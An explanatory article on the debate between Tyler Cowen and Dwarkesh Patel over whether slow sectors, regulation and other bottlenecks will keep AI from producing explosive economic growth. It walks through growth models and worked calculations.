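# Tyler Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel on whether bottlenecks will limit economic growth from AI

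## What did Cowen and Patel disagree about?

In a public conversation in 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen why AI would not make the whole economy grow by 20% a year or more. Cowen replied that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because slow sectors, regulation and people would hold it back.

Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and heads the Mercatus Center there. According to his website, he writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Patel hosts a long-form interview podcast on AI, science and history. TIME's September 2024 profile *Dwarkesh Patel* describes it as one of the most deeply researched podcasts on AI.

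Cowen and Patel spoke at a conference for people who study or promote scientific and economic progress. It took place on 18 and 19 October 2024 at the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, California, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2024*. More than 200 people came, and the institute's list of speakers includes Chad Jones, a Stanford economist whose model of growth became one of the main points of dispute. Patel mentions a talk that Jones gave "yesterday", so the interview was on the second day. Patel released it almost twelve weeks later, on 9 January 2025, according to Audible's *Tyler Cowen* (2025).

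In the interview, dated January 2025, Cowen and Patel discuss two OpenAI models from before that year, GPT-4 and o1. When they spoke, o1 had been out for only five weeks, in a preview version. OpenAI (2024) reported that its new reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for its general model, GPT-4o. But the preview could not browse the web or take in files, and OpenAI at first limited its use to 50 queries a week or fewer. In the research group Epoch AI's ranking of models by capability (*o1-preview*), it was second of 71 at release and has since fallen to 151st of 247. Patel tried to keep the argument from depending on any particular model, complaining that people who hear "AI" think of GPT-4, when he meant systems as smart as humans.

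### What the growth figures mean

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output of goods and services rises in a year, after adjusting for inflation. Output can rise because people work more hours in total or because they produce more per hour. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it grew 2.3% a year in the United States from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Total factor productivity, a broader measure, is output divided by all inputs combined, including labour, machines and buildings.

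Economic growth in the United States is usually compared with a benchmark of 2% a year. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) plots American income per person since 1870 against a line that rises at that rate. Two figures in Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) help show how far apart Cowen and Patel were. The spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, twice what Cowen expects from AI. The AI developer Anthropic, in a set of economic scenarios, labels growth of 15.4% a year "extreme", and that is still below the 20% in Patel's question. Growth of 20% or more across a whole economy is called explosive growth.

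### Barbers and copied workers

Cowen's first answer was that some parts of the economy will use AI badly. By his rough count, government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of American output, and he thought it would take about 30 years for better users of AI to replace the organisations in those sectors that fail to adopt it. He expected less regulated businesses to move quickly, but thought their gains would raise overall growth only modestly. If half of an economy keeps growing at 2%, the other half has to grow at 38% for the whole to reach 20%, which gives his argument some support.

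Cowen also said that fast growth in some sectors causes "cost disease" in the others. Patel explained this with the example of a barber. Suppose software companies double what each employee produces and double their pay. A barber still takes just as long to cut hair, but a barbershop that doesn't raise wages will lose its staff to better jobs. So the shop raises its wages and prices. If customers get haircuts as often as before, haircuts take up a larger share of their spending. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) wrote that the less productive sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy over time, and average growth depends more and more on them.

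Patel's objection was that this mechanism needs a shortage of workers. Wages at the barbershop go up because barbers are scarce and could work elsewhere. An AI worker is software and can be copied, so every barbershop and every restaurant could have 1,000 times the staff, and no one would have to bid workers away from anyone else. (The example asks a lot, since cutting hair also takes a robot. It fits office work much better, and Patel later developed the idea in an essay about companies in which all workers and managers are AIs.)

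Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general pattern. If an economy has five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes far more plentiful, he said, the other four limit output more tightly than before, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. Economists call such a limiting input or slow step a bottleneck. For example, a shop with a thousand barbers and four chairs can cut only four people's hair at a time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices, a routine operation on tables of numbers, at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links because they limit the speed of the whole chain of work.

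Patel then argued from history that a farmer in 2000 BC could have listed plenty of bottlenecks, yet growth eventually rose ten- or a hundredfold. Cowen said that he and the farmer would have agreed that the increase would take a long time. When Patel pressed him on whether a rapid acceleration was at least possible, Cowen pointed to calm financial markets and the forecasts of growth economists.

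### The quarrel over population

One of those economists was Jones, and Patel replied with Jones's own model, whose main input is population. People produce ideas, and an idea, unlike a machine or a field, can serve any number of users at once, so a larger population finds more ideas and everyone gets richer. Patel said the model produces explosive growth when the population is ten times larger. If AIs can do what people do, building more of them amounts to adding people.

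Cowen rejected the model as "far too much a one-factor model". He said the number of people who effectively take part in the world economy had grown enormously, yet many fields had become less innovative until about four years earlier. He thought the quality of the best people and institutions was what mattered. He had made the same argument in early 2024, when Patel asked whether billions of AI copies could stand in for population in the usual explanation of growth. Cowen replied that the number of copies would probably stop mattering at some point, and that the quality of the best system and how well it fitted in with everything around it would matter much more.

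Patel thought Cowen was contradicting himself. If a shortage of the best people limits progress, more of them should help a great deal, yet Cowen had begun by saying that restaurants and other slow sectors would cancel gains at the top. Cowen replied that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. Patel then used figures from Tabarrok. If one in a thousand of America's 164 million workers is a genius, the country has 164,000 of them, and AI might multiply that number by a thousand. Patel asked whether bottlenecks would really cancel all of that. Cowen doubted the premise. He said that high IQ brings surprisingly little extra pay, and that great success comes from people who are very determined and very good at eight or nine things at once. Patel answered that AIs would have the other traits too. He said they would be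 conscientious, work around the clock and write the best reports that drug regulators had ever seen.

Patel later set AI aside and asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen was not sure that the growth rate would noticeably change. He cited Renaissance Florence, a city of about 60,000 people whose art still has few rivals. Patel then asked whether the economy would be as large with a tenth of the people. Cowen said it would not. He argued that shrinking can ruin a society, as it can a company, but that growing does not bring proportional gains. He gave no reason for this asymmetry beyond the comparison with firms and nonprofits.

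Cowen and Patel were partly discussing different things, the size of an economy and its rate of growth. Twice as many workers would almost certainly produce more in total once they had tools and buildings to work with, but output would not necessarily keep growing faster for decades afterwards. Cowen's doubt was about the growth rate, so Patel's case requires a workforce that keeps multiplying rather than one that doubles once.

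Patel's best historical example was China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head. That is a fair reply, since a poor country can copy what richer ones already do and the richest have no one to copy. But the example still partly supports Patel, because China's institutions and its people's habits did not stop it from growing several times as fast as America.

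### Half a percentage point, compounded

About seven minutes into the interview, while arguing with Patel about population, Cowen said AI would raise growth by "something like half a percentage point a year". Over 30 or 40 years that would transform the world, he said, though people would hardly notice it in any single year. He said a drug that now takes 20 years to develop might take ten, but it would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation at the end.

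The difference between two growth rates is measured in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 2.5% is half a percentage point, although the economy is then growing a quarter faster. The effect compounds because each year's growth applies to a total that includes earlier growth. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* years. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) puts American output for 2026 at about $32 trillion, which can be used to convert these rates into dollars.

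| Growth a year | Output added in the first year | Size after 30 years (start = 1) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $640 billion | 1.81 | 35 years |
| 2.5% | $800 billion | 2.10 | 28 years |
| 20% | $6.4 trillion | about 237 | about 4 years |

Cowen called the difference between 2% and 2.5% growth enormous. An economy growing at 2.5% would be 16% larger after 30 years than if it had grown at 2%, and 22% larger after 40. For the American economy, starting from its 2026 size, the gap after 30 years would be about $9 trillion a year. With the faster growth, a country would reach an income in year 30 that it would otherwise reach in year 37 or 38. That head start is well worth having, but it is a modest transformation. Cowen may be counting benefits that output figures capture poorly, such as people being alive because a drug arrived a decade earlier.

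In the 20% row, American output would grow from $32 trillion to about $7,600 trillion in 30 years, dozens of times what the entire world produces now. Patel raised 20% in a question and did not forecast that it would last for 30 years. But just five years of it would make the economy about two and a half times as large, which is more than it would grow in 30 years at Cowen's rate.

### "Diffusion" and what Patel could not picture

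About 44 minutes into the conversation, Patel returned to the subject. He said he kept hearing the words "diffusion" and "bottlenecks" but could not picture anything specific behind them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention to productive use in firms, households and governments. Cowen had earlier named the printing press and electricity as inventions that spread slowly and with difficulty.

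Cowen's answer this time was mostly about people in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said they were the smartest people he had ever met and overrated intelligence because of this. If they stopped, they would easily accept specialists' view that new technology spreads slowly, and he said no one had built a real model to show why AI should be different. Patel offered a simple model in which AIs make more AIs. Cowen said that the classical economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus had already considered workers who multiply. In their account, the human population grew rapidly, and each additional worker on a fixed amount of land added less to the harvest than the one before. Patel asked in what sense their pessimism had been correct, given that the world now has seven billion people and many more ideas and industries. Cowen granted that Ricardo and Malthus had been too pessimistic but held that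 they understood the logic. Patel then moved on to Adam Smith's pin factory.

Patel had reason to be dissatisfied, because he had asked why a useful machine should take decades to reach a hospital, and diminishing returns explain only why a millionth AI worker might add little. Cowen had given better answers much earlier in the hour: clinical trials that last as long as they did before, a power station that takes ten years to build, and a committee at a mid-tier state university that meets to plan for AI in the curriculum and produces a report. When asked directly what the bottlenecks were, he had gestured at the audience and said "Humans." He thought many people would see the benefits of AI and resist it anyway, because they had brought up their children for a different world.

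### What the two men share

Cowen believed AI would become very capable. He told Patel that o1 had impressed him and that progress had been quicker than he expected. He had already given up the economics questions he wrote for GPT-4 because they were too easy. He said he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts within three years, and he thought most economists were "blind and asleep" to what strong AI could do. He expected full employment to last and worried more about how people would cope with the change. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported this view again in May 2026.

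Patel expects a longer wait than his opening question suggests. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade or two, meaning something like AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The essay's subtitle calls him "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". Both men therefore expect AI to transform the world, but not soon. They disagree about how quickly capable AI would raise output once it exists. Patel thinks that AIs with the full abilities of human workers would spread through firms very quickly, and that today's models have spread slowly because they lack those abilities. Cowen thinks that even such AIs would still be slowed by existing institutions, shortages and people.

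Better models alone should therefore do little to change Cowen's estimate, and so far it has not changed. According to a description of his 2026 keynote, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still thought human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

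## Why does Cowen expect only half a percentage point?

Cowen set out his reasons most fully in a blog post of 3 February 2025, a few weeks after the interview came out. He repeated his half-point forecast there and called it "very much a guess". He didn't calculate it from a model. He thought standard growth models would give unreliable answers, since AI is partly like extra workers, partly like extra machines and partly like a better way of using both. He compared it to technology from Star Trek landing in the backyard, and said the question was how long people would take to fit it in with everything else they do.

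### The slow half

Cowen's figure of half the economy comes from rough shares he gave Patel: about 18% for government consumption, almost 20% for healthcare and 6 to 7% for education. These add up to about 45%, which leaves about 5% for nonprofits, whose share he wasn't sure of.

The categories overlap, though. A state university is part of both government and education, and a charitable hospital is part of both healthcare and the nonprofit sector, so Cowen's sum counts some output twice. The official US accounts avoid this by assigning each workplace to a single industry. If all education were public and all nonprofits were hospitals, Cowen's figures would come to about 38%, and public hospitals would lower it further. About 40% is easier to defend than half. Cowen has since allowed for this, saying in a podcast by the AI company Sana that the share is at least 40% and maybe 50% (*AI will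 change everything, just not all at once*).

These sectors matter to him because organisations in them can survive without using AI. A software company that ignores AI may lose its customers within a few years, but a university won't close because a rival uses AI to mark essays faster. Cowen wrote that he could convince a sceptic by having him sit in on a meeting of a faculty senate, the body through which professors help run an American university.

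Computers are a good precedent for the cost disease that Cowen expects. They have become enormously more powerful and are now everywhere, but information technology has made up only a few per cent of US output throughout the past 40 years, according to a chart that Jones showed in May 2026. Prices fell so quickly that people spent hardly any more of their income on computing, even though they used far more of it.

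### Inputs that AI does not supply

Cowen's example of a scarce input is drug approval. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the number of new drugs would still depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, approved them. Cowen expects drugs to arrive in half the time they take now. That would be very good for patients, who would get every drug some years sooner. But it would do less for growth than it seems, because the number of new drugs a year would rise permanently only if companies and regulators could also handle more trials at once.

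This bottleneck could loosen. The more good drugs are waiting, the more patients and companies stand to gain from faster approval. Cowen wrote that the limit applies "until the FDA gets its act together". Experiments may be harder to speed up. In the Sana podcast, he doubted that computer simulation could replace them in most sciences within 20 or 30 years, and he expected millions of people to find work testing the ideas AIs come up with.

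He makes a similar argument about energy. The new nuclear plants he mentioned to Patel would supply only a "smidgen" of the power a huge AI workforce would need. In July 2025 he gave *The Economist* a longer list of such limits, including regulation, data shortages and human stupidity (Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025)).

People may also resist the changes AI brings. Cowen pointed out in the podcast that employers are slow to cut wages or lay people off, and thought they would be just as slow to tell a 40-year-old that everything about her job had changed. He expected smarter AIs to attract more resentment. This is plausible, but it can't support a specific growth estimate, because Cowen told Patel that he had no prediction of how the public fight over AI would go.

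### The worst performer

Cowen's post also uses the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist explains that it is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The model describes work in which the weakest part determines how good the result is. Cowen's example is basketball, where opponents can keep taking open shots against a team's worst defender, however good the other four are.

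Cowen argued that humans will soon be the worst performers in offices that use AI. A manager who can't tell a very good report from an excellent one gains little from a model that writes excellent ones. Cowen told his readers that they weren't smart enough to notice directly how much better OpenAI's o5, then hypothetical, would be than its o3. He made an exception for complex calculations that AI can do without people.

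The argument works only while people remain part of the process. Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, raised this with Cowen, giving the example of call centres, where AI agents could soon handle calls by themselves. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy. He thought some sectors would run on AI alone, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years. The O-ring model can't predict how long firms will keep people involved, so this forecast is a separate assumption, which Patel challenges with his argument about copied AI workers.

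### Electricity and the 2% line

Cowen wrote that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that AI would be faster. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* reports that electric motors took about fifty years after their invention to transform factories. Older factories ran all their machines by belts and shafts from a single steam engine. Owners gained little by swapping the engine for a motor, and the large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

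Cowen's other historical argument is that US growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, despite electricity, cars and computers. He admitted that he couldn't explain this, but he warned against confidence in any forecast very far from 2%. Jones offered a hypothesis to explain it in a podcast that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school. He suggested that each major technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, and that growth would then slow if another technology didn't take over. If he is right, AI might keep growth at 2% for another fifty years rather than raise it.

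The historical record is therefore awkward for Cowen as well as Patel. A rise to 2.5% that lasted 30 or 40 years would also be a break with the past, and even electricity didn't cause such a break.

### Do the reasons add up to half a point?

Suppose half of the economy gains nothing from AI, and each half keeps a fixed share of the total. If the other half grows 1 percentage point faster, the whole economy grows half a point faster. If it grows 20 points faster, the whole economy grows 10 points faster. Correcting Cowen's sector shares makes little difference. With a slow part of 40%, the economy-wide gains are 0.6 and 12 points. Slow sectors reduce the gain from AI, but it stays small only if the fast sectors also gain little.

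Fixed shares are too generous to AI, however, because of cost disease. A better calculation uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer of the two dominates the result. People can't easily replace nursing with software, so suppose that the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5. If *A* is the output of the fast half and *B* the output of the slow half, and both start at 1, total output is:

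2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

If *B* stays at 1 while AI raises *A* tenfold, total output rises to 1.82. A thousandfold rise in *A* brings it to about 2.00. Over 30 years, these gains come to about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points a year. No rise in *A* can take output past 2, because 1/*A* never falls below zero. The example also shows cost disease, since the tenfold rise cuts the fast half's share of spending from 50% to about 9%.

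Cowen has a strong argument against lasting explosive growth, as long as the slow half stays slow. An economy growing at 20% a year would reach the ceiling in about four years. But the ceiling allows more than four times the growth he predicts. For AI to add only half a point a year, the fast half would have to produce 38% more after 30 years than it would have without AI, which is about 1 extra point of growth a year.

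That is a forecast of slow progress even in the sectors that should do best. It is hard to reconcile with Cowen's remark to Patel that change would come "very quickly" in less regulated sectors. He could reply that these sectors are small or that their gains will soon run out, but then his forecast would depend much more on those claims than on the size of government and healthcare.

### Jones's weak links

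Jones has worked out a much fuller version of this argument with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The tasks are weak links, meaning that none can fully replace another, and the elasticity between them is 0.3. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by:

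(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. An infinite amount of it would make the country about 2% richer if the elasticity were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. This supports Cowen's answer to people who point to AI's success at coding. He agrees that the revolution in coding has already arrived, but says it is an open question how far better code can improve everything else.

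Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, and is infinitely productive at it. Output rises by only 18%. (Conversable Economist gives 19% from Jones's journal article, which matches the formula's result when rounded.) Spread over 30 years, this is a little under 0.6 points a year, close to Cowen's guess. But the result depends heavily on the elasticity and the share of work that AI takes over. The table applies the same formula to several cases.

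| Share of the economy AI does perfectly | Elasticity | Output (start = 1) | Points a year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 |
| One third | 0.75 | 3.38 | 4.1 |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.3 |

These cases assume a fixed set of tasks that AI can do. In the full model, automation helps people find new ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Growth therefore speeds up, but slowly at first, because people still do the remaining tasks and get only about 0.5% better at them each year.

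Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two rates of machine improvement. When machines keep improving at their past rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth, while Cowen's half point would make it about 19% higher. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Both cases include weak links, so whether growth is close to Cowen's forecast or much higher depends more on how fast machines improve.

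Their estimate of that speed is fragile. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT's results indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

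The long-run outcome also depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need a person, perfectly automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, and growth then falls back to the pace at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building as examples of such tasks.

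Jones writes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the "vast majority" of the weak links. In the podcast with Stanford's business school, he said that many of the simulations eventually reach growth of 30% a year or more, but that the change is barely noticeable for about 75 years. He also said he saw no reason why growth couldn't be significantly faster within 25 years. He therefore supports Cowen's view less reliably than the interview with Patel suggested.

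Some readers think even Jones's fast case is too slow. In a newer version of the paper, that case has growth rising to 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, and he also co-leads a Federal Reserve group on productivity and jobs (SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people expect from AI, but his March 2026 draft paper with Tonetti, which lists only academic posts for him, already contained the argument for slow growth.

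### A guess he has kept

In the Sana podcast, Cowen supported his number with a comparison to 1995 to 1998. He said better software and stock management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point in those years, so a gain of that size is possible. He agreed that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but he expected about the same gain because he saw people's ability to adopt AI, rather than its quality, as the bottleneck.

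The comparison is inconclusive. The Bennett School's estimate for broadband in the late 1990s is twice as large, and Cowen's forecast may be too low if adoption limits AI to what computing achieved in those years. But the boom he describes lasted three years, and he expects AI's effect to last for decades.

Cowen has sometimes allowed for a higher figure. In an interview on 12 January 2026, he kept half a point as his main forecast but accepted that a full point was possible, according to TBPN Digest, a site that summarises interviews. According to the same summary, he said a full point would solve America's debt problem, while half a point would leave the country on a knife's edge. In the Sana podcast, he said growth of 2.5% would be enough to fix the budget deficit. In his May 2026 keynote, he kept to half a point, according to New Savanna.

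His forecast is also about measured output, which he thinks will leave out much of what AI does. A cure for pancreatic cancer would be worth a great deal, but there is no earlier price to compare it with, so he doubts it would raise the measured growth rate much.

Cowen told Hellermark that he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw the most inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI. He said there was "no logical barrier" to this but thought it highly unlikely.

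## How does Patel answer the bottleneck argument?

Most of Patel's objections to Cowen come from his view of AI as a supply of workers, who could join slow institutions or set up rivals to them. Cowen instead treats AI as a tool that these institutions will have to learn to use. In October 2025, Patel told the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that software able to replace a person would differ from earlier inventions because "it's labor itself". He compared it to adding ten billion people to the planet.

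### If workers stop being scarce

Patel is right that the usual account of cost disease no longer holds once employers can copy workers. But Cowen's reply, that some other input then becomes scarce, doesn't depend on wages. If half the economy stays slow, total output has the same limit whether people or AIs work in the fast half. Copied workers raise that limit only if they also speed up the slow half, for example by handling a hospital's insurance claims or marking a university's exams.

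Cowen also said that each extra unit of intelligence would be worth less than the last. That is true for a fixed list of problems, but people would also find new uses for cheaper intelligence, as they did for cheaper computing, so the value of each extra unit could fall more slowly than he implied.

A better argument against Cowen came from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Patel interviewed in *AGI is still 30 years away*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and Patel has invested in it. Erdil pointed out that people who lose their jobs to AI can move into work that AI can't do. If everyone in the fast half of the economy in the earlier two-sector example moved to the slow half and doubled its output, the ceiling on total output would rise from two times the starting level to four. Reaching that ceiling over 30 years would add about 4.7 percentage points a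 year to growth. The real gain would be smaller because many accountants would have to retrain as nurses, but it could be much smaller and still exceed half a percentage point.

Besiroglu thought the O-ring argument was too weak to support Cowen's conclusion. The O-ring model multiplies the quality of all the inputs, so if one input stays the same while the others keep improving, output grows without limit. Output has a ceiling only in stricter models, such as Jones's weak-links model. Patel objected that people might contribute nothing, or do harm, in a company designed by AIs, and that multiplying by zero gives zero. Besiroglu asked why such a company would keep people in the process.

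Erdil wanted economists to name the tasks AI can't do and give numbers for how large a share of the economy those tasks make up and how hard they are to replace. It is fair to ask this of Cowen, who calls his forecast a guess. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied such numbers.

### Growth has sped up before

Patel used his example of a farmer in 2000 BC to argue that the same reasoning about bottlenecks would once have ruled out the modern economy. He told Karpathy that annual growth was roughly 0.02% about 10,000 years ago and 0.2% before the Industrial Revolution, and is roughly 2% now. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 20%, the rate he asked Cowen about.

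Karpathy expected growth to stay at 2%. He said he had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the output figures and couldn't find them, because each invention spreads too gradually to visibly change the curve. He added that computers had also taken over human work without changing the trend. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution did change the trend, although no single invention caused it, and that he expected AI to do the same.

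The long record shows that growth can rise to a much higher rate, but it gives little support for a sudden rise. Cowen told Patel that sustained growth began in England in the 1620s at about 1% a year, according to the economic historian Greg Clark, and that 1.5% was typical of the Industrial Revolution. On those figures, two centuries of progress raised the annual growth rate by half a percentage point.

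China grew much faster. Cowen replied that it started very poor and is now only a little richer per person than Mexico. His second point is about how long fast growth lasts, but Patel was asking whether it can happen at all. Erdil thought AI could outdo China, which added factories and machines very quickly but didn't add workers at a comparable rate. He estimated that 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, and 10% more capital raises it by about 3%. If both grew by 20% a year, output would therefore grow by about 18% a year before any gain from new technology. But an AI workforce in a rich country would have to invent its own improvements, while China could copy them.

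Patel saw another contradiction in Cowen's position. He asked why ten billion extra workers would make hardly any difference when people at the conference believed that reforming the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, could speed up growth. Cowen answered that most inputs bring diminishing returns. The two beliefs are compatible if good institutions are scarcer than clever workers. But they also imply that reform would bring larger gains than ever once AI workers were plentiful, and Cowen's forecast allows for little reform of that kind.

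### What more researchers would do

A guest in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* explains that a shortage of human researchers limits growth in Jones's model. If AIs could do the research, growth would be much faster. How long it would stay faster depends on whether good ideas become harder to find.

A simple version of the model shows this. Let *A* stand for the stock of useful ideas, which determines output per person, and *R* for the number of researchers. The growth rate of *A* is:

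*c* × *R* / *A*

The constant *c* measures how productive research is. Dividing by *A* means that the more people already know, the more researchers they need to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. Suppose *R* and *A* both grow by 2% a year. The table shows the growth of output per person if the number of researchers suddenly doubles or rises tenfold and then goes back to growing by 2% a year.

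| Years after the rise | Twice as many researchers | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Patel was therefore right that a tenfold rise produces explosive growth in a model of this kind, but the growth rate halves within about five years and eventually returns to where it began. Income ends up ten times as high as it would otherwise have been.

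Cowen rejected Jones's model because the effective population of the world economy had grown a great deal while many fields became less innovative. But in this version of the model, growth stays at 2% while the number of researchers keeps rising. Cowen's evidence counts against a model in which more people always mean faster growth, but Jones's model doesn't predict that.

His complaint that it has only one factor is more serious. Epoch AI's guest suggests that a theory named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter may fit some industries better. In that theory, companies invest in new products only if a patent or trade secret gives them a temporary monopoly. Extra researchers then help less, because a company has little reason to pay for developing a product that it expects rivals to copy at once.

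Cowen's other objection was that the best people matter more than the number of people. Patel accepted much of this in December 2025, writing that the most able people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so anyone who compares a model with an average employee will overestimate what the model can earn. But he concluded that the best people are scarce because nobody can copy them, and that a future model that matched them would remove that limit.

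### When output buys more workers

Growth keeps accelerating only if a larger economy also produces more workers. Patel told Karpathy that this happened for most of history, when growing populations found more ideas and carried them out. He said it stopped when populations in the richest countries levelled off. AI could restart this process, because a company can spend its profits on more AIs.

Let *L* be the number of workers, all of them AIs for simplicity, and let *A* now be the output of each one. Total output is:

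*Y* = *A* × *L*

Suppose owners spend part of this output on new AIs, so the workforce gains *s* × *Y* workers a year. The workforce then grows at a rate of *s* × *A*. If that rate is 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year as long as *A* stays the same. If the AIs find ideas that double *A*, growth rises to 10%, and the larger workforce finds the next ideas sooner. This is what Patel meant when he told Cowen that AIs can make more AIs.

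Besiroglu tried to estimate how fast the loop could make the economy grow. One of Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $30,000 and, by some estimates, does roughly as much computation as a human brain. If it could run software as capable as a brain, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. From this he estimated that the economy might double about once a year. However, people earn those wages while skilled workers are scarce, so the millionth AI accountant would earn much less than the first.

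Cowen's reply about Ricardo and Malthus amounts to adding a scarce input, *F*, to the formula. For them it was land. For AI it might be energy, or the time of patients in clinical trials. Output becomes:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *F*^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is below one, so each new worker adds less than the one before. Erdil's figure for labour suggests a value of about 0.6. At that value, doubling the workforce raises output by 52%, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 63. The workforce now grows at the rate *s* × *A* × (*F*/*L*)^(1 − *a*), which falls as *L* rises unless *A* or *F* rises enough to offset this.

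With *F* fixed, growth accelerates only if each 1% added to the workforce leads to ideas that raise *A* by more than 0.4%. To keep the economy growing at 20% a year, *A* would have to rise by 8% a year, or by 6% if *F* grew by 5% a year. American labour productivity, which rises with extra machinery as well as better ideas, grew by only 2.3% a year in the six decades after 1947. Patel's argument therefore works only if AIs are far better at finding ideas than people have been, as well as far more numerous.

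But diminishing returns of this kind don't produce Cowen's estimate of half a point of extra annual growth either. If the workforce grew a thousandfold over 30 years, output would still rise by about 15% a year, even with no new ideas and no more of the scarce input. AI would add just half a point if it enlarged the workforce by only 28% over those 30 years. For Cowen's estimate to hold, either the bottleneck must be stricter, with a ceiling like the one in Jones's model, or the world must put very few AI workers to use.

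Energy seems unlikely to impose such a ceiling. Cowen himself said that if the labour force doubled, energy use would probably double over time. If the energy supply grew by 5% a year, it would more than quadruple in 30 years. If most of the extra power ran AI workers, annual economic growth would probably rise by more than half a percentage point.

Some people who take the loop seriously are unsure of the result. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the forecaster Matthew Barnett says that even a cheap system as good as people at everything might not raise growth above 30% a year. Patel has also accepted a form of diminishing returns. He wrote in December 2025 that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

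### A company without people

Patel's January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how copied AI workers might get around slow organisations. He developed it with Erdil and Besiroglu, and was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such companies will work. He assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can, and argues that their main advantage over people would come from being digital.

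A company could copy its best workers, along with their skills and judgement. Google could run a million versions of its top engineers, or copy a whole successful team and give it a thousand projects. It could also make smaller, specialised versions that cost less to run, a process called distillation. An AI that runs data centres, for example, would have information about every component in them.

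Patel's main example is "mega-Sundar", an AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai learns about his company from summaries and meetings. Mega-Sundar would send out copies of itself to manage every team, then merge what they learned into a single mind. Google could also give mega-Sundar more computing power to think with. Patel thought it might be sensible to spend $100 billion a year on this, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

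The last advantage is that such companies could evolve. Patel takes this idea from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't reproduce and take over every industry. Branwen answered that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its staff, knowledge and working habits into a new firm, and competition would then select the most successful versions.

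These abilities would remove several real bottlenecks. Hiring would take minutes, training one worker would train them all, and a manager would no longer have to guess what other departments were doing. Such a firm also wouldn't have the weak human performers in Cowen's O-ring argument.

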